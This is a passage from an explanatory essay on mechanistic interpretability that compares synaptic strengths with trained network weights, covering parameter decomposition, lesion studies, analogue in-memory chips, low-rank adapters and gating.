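GPT-2 small is an intermediate test case, because earlier researchers had worked out which of its attention heads help it predict the right name in sentences about two people. Cao and colleagues split all 72 of its matrices and found subcomponents that match several of the known steps, such as detecting a repeated name. Removing one pair of subcomponents largely suppressed the attention pattern of a known head. Some subcomponents were less specific than expected. For example, one responded to any word after a name, whereas the known mechanism depends on which name it was.

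Even a correct set of subcomponents would be only part of the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their circuit diagrams estimate how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not what function connects them. The decomposition does not cover the nonlinear units between the matrices, where the effect of one subcomponent can depend on what the others contribute. In the terms of Machamer and colleagues, it identifies candidates for the entities in a mechanism, but much of what the arrows in the diagrams stand for is still unknown.

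## Where the comparison between synapses and trained weights holds and where it fails

Parameter decomposition can split a trained weight of 0.2 into 0.15 for dates and 0.05 for addresses. A physiologist can analyse a synaptic strength of 0.2 mV into ten release sites, a release probability of 0.2 and a quantal size of 0.1 mV. The two results look alike, and two arguments use what is true of one kind of number to draw conclusions about the other. Both arguments fail, although they reach opposite conclusions.

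### Two arguments by analogy

One argument concludes that trained weights must be compound:

1. Several quantities jointly set the strength of a synapse.
2. Engineers modelled artificial weights on synaptic strengths.
3. Therefore, several quantities jointly set an artificial weight.

Both premises are roughly true, but the conclusion does not follow, because a model can leave out parts of the thing it copies. The artificial unit keeps the number that multiplies the signal but not the processes that set it. If a modeller copies synapses A and B into an artificial network, both become a weight of 0.2, and nothing in the network records that A had ten release sites and B had five. A trained weight has no release probability, known or unknown. It may have parts of some other kind, but the evidence for them has to come from the network.

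The opposite argument starts from the file:

1. A trained weight is one stored number, with no lower-level process beneath it.
2. Anything without parts is a single mechanism.
3. Therefore, a trained weight is a single mechanism.

Taken literally, the claim that anything without parts is a single mechanism contradicts the usual definitions of a mechanism, by which something without parts can only be a component of one. A more charitable version says that anything without parts has a single role. A weight that helped with both dates and addresses would be a counterexample, and a computer chip provides a real one.

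In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I. Others had already reconstructed the chip's wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors while it started up three video games. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of a smaller group stopped only one game, so a researcher might conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors".

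Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors are all of one physical type and form simple circuits, such as binary adders, that any program can use. A transistor in an adder has one role in that circuit but contributes to many things in the games, so anyone claiming that a part has one role has to specify the level of description. The test was also crude because it recorded only whether a game started. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single operation.

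### What carries over

Brains and artificial networks both multiply and add signals, so the individual factors cannot be recovered from a product alone, and the effects of parallel paths sum. One neuron can excite another directly while inhibiting it through a third, just as two paths between artificial units can nearly cancel.

Sometimes the weights between two units appear to cancel even though the first unit does affect the second. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes a unit in an image classifier that detects boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas, whichever side the fine pattern is on. It receives input from two groups of detectors, one for each arrangement. At any position, an earlier unit that responds to fine patterns excites one group and inhibits the other. Multiplying the weights along each path from this unit to the boundary detector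 and adding the products therefore gives about zero.

Suppose the two routes contribute 0.5 and −0.5. The effect is 0.5 on an image that activates only the detectors in the excitatory route, because rectification blocks the other route, and −0.5 on an image that activates only the detectors in the inhibitory route. The earlier unit therefore has an effect in both cases, although its total weight is zero. The effect of a synapse also depends on context, for instance on whether other inputs are already exciting the same branch of the dendrite.

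In both neuroscience and neural network research, interventions reveal more than the size of a connection does, but their results are easy to misread. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Ablation can show that a component matters, but different accounts of what it does may predict the same result. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself does. A related problem in language models is that later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

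Disabling two components together can reveal redundancy that disabling only one would miss. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Activity on both sides of a motor area predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. The two sides are therefore partly redundant, and each can restore the other. Similarly, if two weights both help a network choose a quotation mark and removing either one alone has little effect, removing both may reveal their role.

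### What does not carry over

Other properties of synapses have no counterpart in a stored weight:

| | Synapse | Weight in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to double its value | More release sites, more likely release or a larger response to each packet | One edit |
| Effect of repeated use | Strength can fall or rise within milliseconds | None |
| Same input twice | Responses differ by chance | Same product |
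| Parts | Release sites, vesicles, receptors | None until a researcher chooses a decomposition |

Because of the first three differences, a synapse's behaviour can't be predicted from its average strength alone. A weight of 0.2, by contrast, multiplies any input by 0.2, however often the network has used it.

The last difference is not absolute, because physiologists also make choices when they divide up a synapse, such as whether N counts release zones or waiting vesicles. But the zones and vesicles exist whichever they choose to count, and an electron microscope can show both. The split of 0.2 into 0.15 and 0.05 depends on what the method is designed to do and on the texts it uses. Researchers can test whether the split predicts the effect of an edit, but they cannot check it against an underlying structure.

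### One weight on several devices

A trained weight can acquire physical parts if the hardware changes. Digital chips store a weight as a pattern of bits, which they can copy without error. Some experimental chips are analogue and store it in devices whose conductance, or how easily current flows through them, represents the number. A conductance cannot be negative, so the chip subtracts one from another:

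weight = G⁺ − G⁻

In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023), the devices for G⁺ add charge to a capacitor and those for G⁻ remove it. The researchers used either two or four devices per weight. They put a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on more than 140 million devices, and it reached 98.1% of the software version's accuracy.

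On such a chip, a weight of 0.2 could be stored as G⁺ − G⁻ with values of 0.2 − 0 or 0.5 − 0.3, and either raising G⁺ or lowering G⁻ could increase it to 0.3. The weight therefore can't be read as a single mechanism in the composition or intervention sense, though it could be when it was a number in a file. Its role in the network stays the same if the chip stores it accurately enough. If the weight helped with both dates and addresses before, removing it will still harm both.

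Storing weights in physical devices also reintroduces noise and change over time. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes a chip whose devices lose conductance after they are set. A weight of 0.2 can be stored as the difference between two conductances, G⁺ − G⁻, such as 0.2 − 0 or 0.5 − 0.3. If every conductance fell by 10%, both versions would become 0.18, and the chip could correct this by scaling up its results. But each device drifts at a slightly different rate. If only G⁺ fell by 10%, the first version would become 0.18 and the second 0.15. Two equal weights can therefore become unequal over time, much as synapses of equal strength can respond differently to a burst of spikes.

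Le Gallo and colleagues kept the devices of the unused sign near zero, one of their least noisy states. They also compared writing the same weights with one active device each and with up to two. An image classifier was 92.2% accurate with one device and 92.8% with up to two, compared with 93.7% in software. The second device made the weights more accurate but did not change their function. The researchers had trained the network with noise added to its weights so that small errors would do little harm.

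### Adapters and gates

Some trained networks have explicit factors even in software. A *low-rank adapter* is a cheap way to retrain a model. It leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

new matrix = W + BA

The file stores B and A separately, and training changes both, so the added part of a weight really is a product or a sum of products. But *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that many pairs of matrices give the same BA, in the same way that many pairs of query and key matrices give the same attention scores.

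Deleting one component of an adapter can therefore be a meaningless experiment. Suppose a rank-two adapter changes one weight by 0.2. The two components could contribute 0.1 + 0.1 or 5 − 4.8, depending on which of the equivalent pairs of matrices the file contains. Deleting the first component leaves a change of 0.1 in one case and −4.8 in the other, although the two adapters were equivalent before the deletion. Kim proves that, under certain conditions, the damage from deleting one component can be arbitrarily large, depending only on the choice of pair.

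A convention can settle the choice. *W2T* (2026) uses singular value decomposition, which writes the change as a sum of rank-one pieces whose read directions are perpendicular to each other, as are their write directions. Unless some singular values are equal, every equivalent pair gives the same pieces. This makes adapters easier to compare, but the model's mechanisms may not be perpendicular.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, remove most of the ambiguity by changing the adapter. Between A and B they add a step that sets negative signals to zero and keeps only the few largest. The only remaining ambiguity is the order of the components and a positive scale factor shared by all of them, because most other changes would alter which signals pass. A synapse's factors can be distinguished for a similar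 reason, because chance acts between p and q and its effect shows in how much the responses vary.

Adapters also show that a component with a simple structure need not have a single role. A rank-one adapter has one read direction and one write direction, which are fixed apart from their scale and sign. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained 448 adapters, one for each of seven matrices in every layer of a language model with 32 billion parameters. Together, the adapters recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement that full retraining gave on three reasoning tests. The researchers used another language model to classify each adapter by the texts on which it was most active. It classified only 22% as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the network's ordinary units, and the rest as broad, noisy or mixed. These classifications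 describe when an adapter is active. The researchers also tried to show what each adapter does to the output, but the results were inconclusive.

Conversely, adapters with many more parameters can seem to do one fairly simple thing. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors each adapter added to the model at 40 tokens from two unrelated passages. For most of the tasks, these vectors almost always lay along a single line. However, adding the same vector can have different consequences in later layers.

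*Gating* is a different kind of factor, because its value changes with the input. In many language models, a unit multiplies one signal by another, the gate, before passing on the result. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives a formula for what a rank-one adapter adds to such a layer. For a single unit, it amounts to:

contribution = (read · x) × gate(x) × write × output weight

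Here x is the input to the layer. Suppose the write value and the output weight multiply to 0.4. This part of the connection then acts like a weight of 0.2 when the gate is at 0.5, and like a weight of 0.04 when the gate is at 0.1. Changing the write value changes the size of the effect for every input, while changing the weights that control the gate can change which inputs have an effect. The two can be changed separately, somewhat like q and p.

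But the compound quantity here is the effective connection, and each stored weight in the formula is still one number. The gate also belongs to the whole unit and scales everything that passes through it, whereas the release probability p can differ between two synapses on the same neuron. Unlike p, the gate adds no randomness, because it always has the same value for the same input.

### Synapses with several roles

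Artificial weights often serve several computations, and synapses probably do too. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning. Researchers could work out details of an animal's task from the combined activity of many neurons, even after excluding every neuron that was selective on its own. The information was spread over cells whose individual responses were mixed. If one such cell drives another during two tasks, and both tasks depend on the second cell's response, the synapse between them has two roles.

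This evidence is about neurons, so applying it to single synapses is an inference. That inference also needs evidence that the brain uses the information. Hu and colleagues note that researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. To show that a synapse has two roles, an experimenter would have to block that synapse alone during each task and find that performance on both got worse.

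Still, a biological part can have more than one job. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a set of rough notes by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, compares units that respond to unrelated things with genes that have several unrelated effects, a property biologists call pleiotropy.

### Is a network with known weights easier to explain?

Olah also argues, in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), that artificial networks are much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without noise or synaptic fatigue, edit any weight, and return to exactly the same network years later. Unlike a connectome, a network's file contains every weight. Image networks reuse the same weights at every position in a picture, so they have fewer distinct units to study. Olah counts about 1,000 in the early layers of one such network,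 compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex. He concludes that a patient researcher can "literally read algorithms directly off the weights".

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that complete access to a network is not enough to understand it. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and people understand those lines. After training, they have every weight and can compute any activity, but they still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised the same problem for artificial networks whose connections, activity, learning rule and entire training history are known.

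Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Much of what people know also consists of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that has learned such facts must store them, so a short description of its weights would have to leave out most of these facts. Lillicrap and Kording therefore advise neuroscientists to study the rules by which the brain develops and learns, which may be compact even if the resulting connections are not.

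This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will find a short explanation of a whole network, but it does not rule out short explanations of its parts. The circuit for closing quotation marks needed only nine weights, and a clear rule about "import" and "from" described one weight. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that researchers may eventually find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Researchers do not have to choose between the two approaches. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests that a theory of training could help interpretability by explaining how mechanisms develop.

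Complete access to a network reveals a weight's value but not its role. Voss and colleagues, who share Olah's optimism, compare weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program, which mean little without knowing what the variables stand for. But access makes hypotheses about roles much easier to test. Jonas and Kording mention the demanding standard of describing a part so accurately that a synthetic replacement works in its place. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* reports that researchers have done something close to this by writing a large part of an image network from scratch and inserting it into the model.

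*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses how fully researchers can measure and manipulate large language models, but calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" because its researchers do not yet share a framework. Interpretability and neuroscience also share some methods. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activity, is essentially a technique from brain imaging. In both fields, the information a probe reads may play no part in the behaviour. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks to find out which ones work.

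In a 2026 keynote to neuroscientists, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot understand the models probably cannot understand the brain either. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an account by a neuroscientist who attended, accepts this reasoning but says that many in the audience want to understand animals rather than intelligence in general. The reasoning also depends on brains being harder in every relevant way. Lillicrap and Kording agree that a trained image network should be far easier to understand than a human brain, but they mention features that could make brains easier in some respects, such as strong division into modules, nearly linear responses and high noise. If a synapse in a well-separated reflex path has only one function, its role could be easier to find than that of a weight in a language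 model, even though its strength is much harder to measure.
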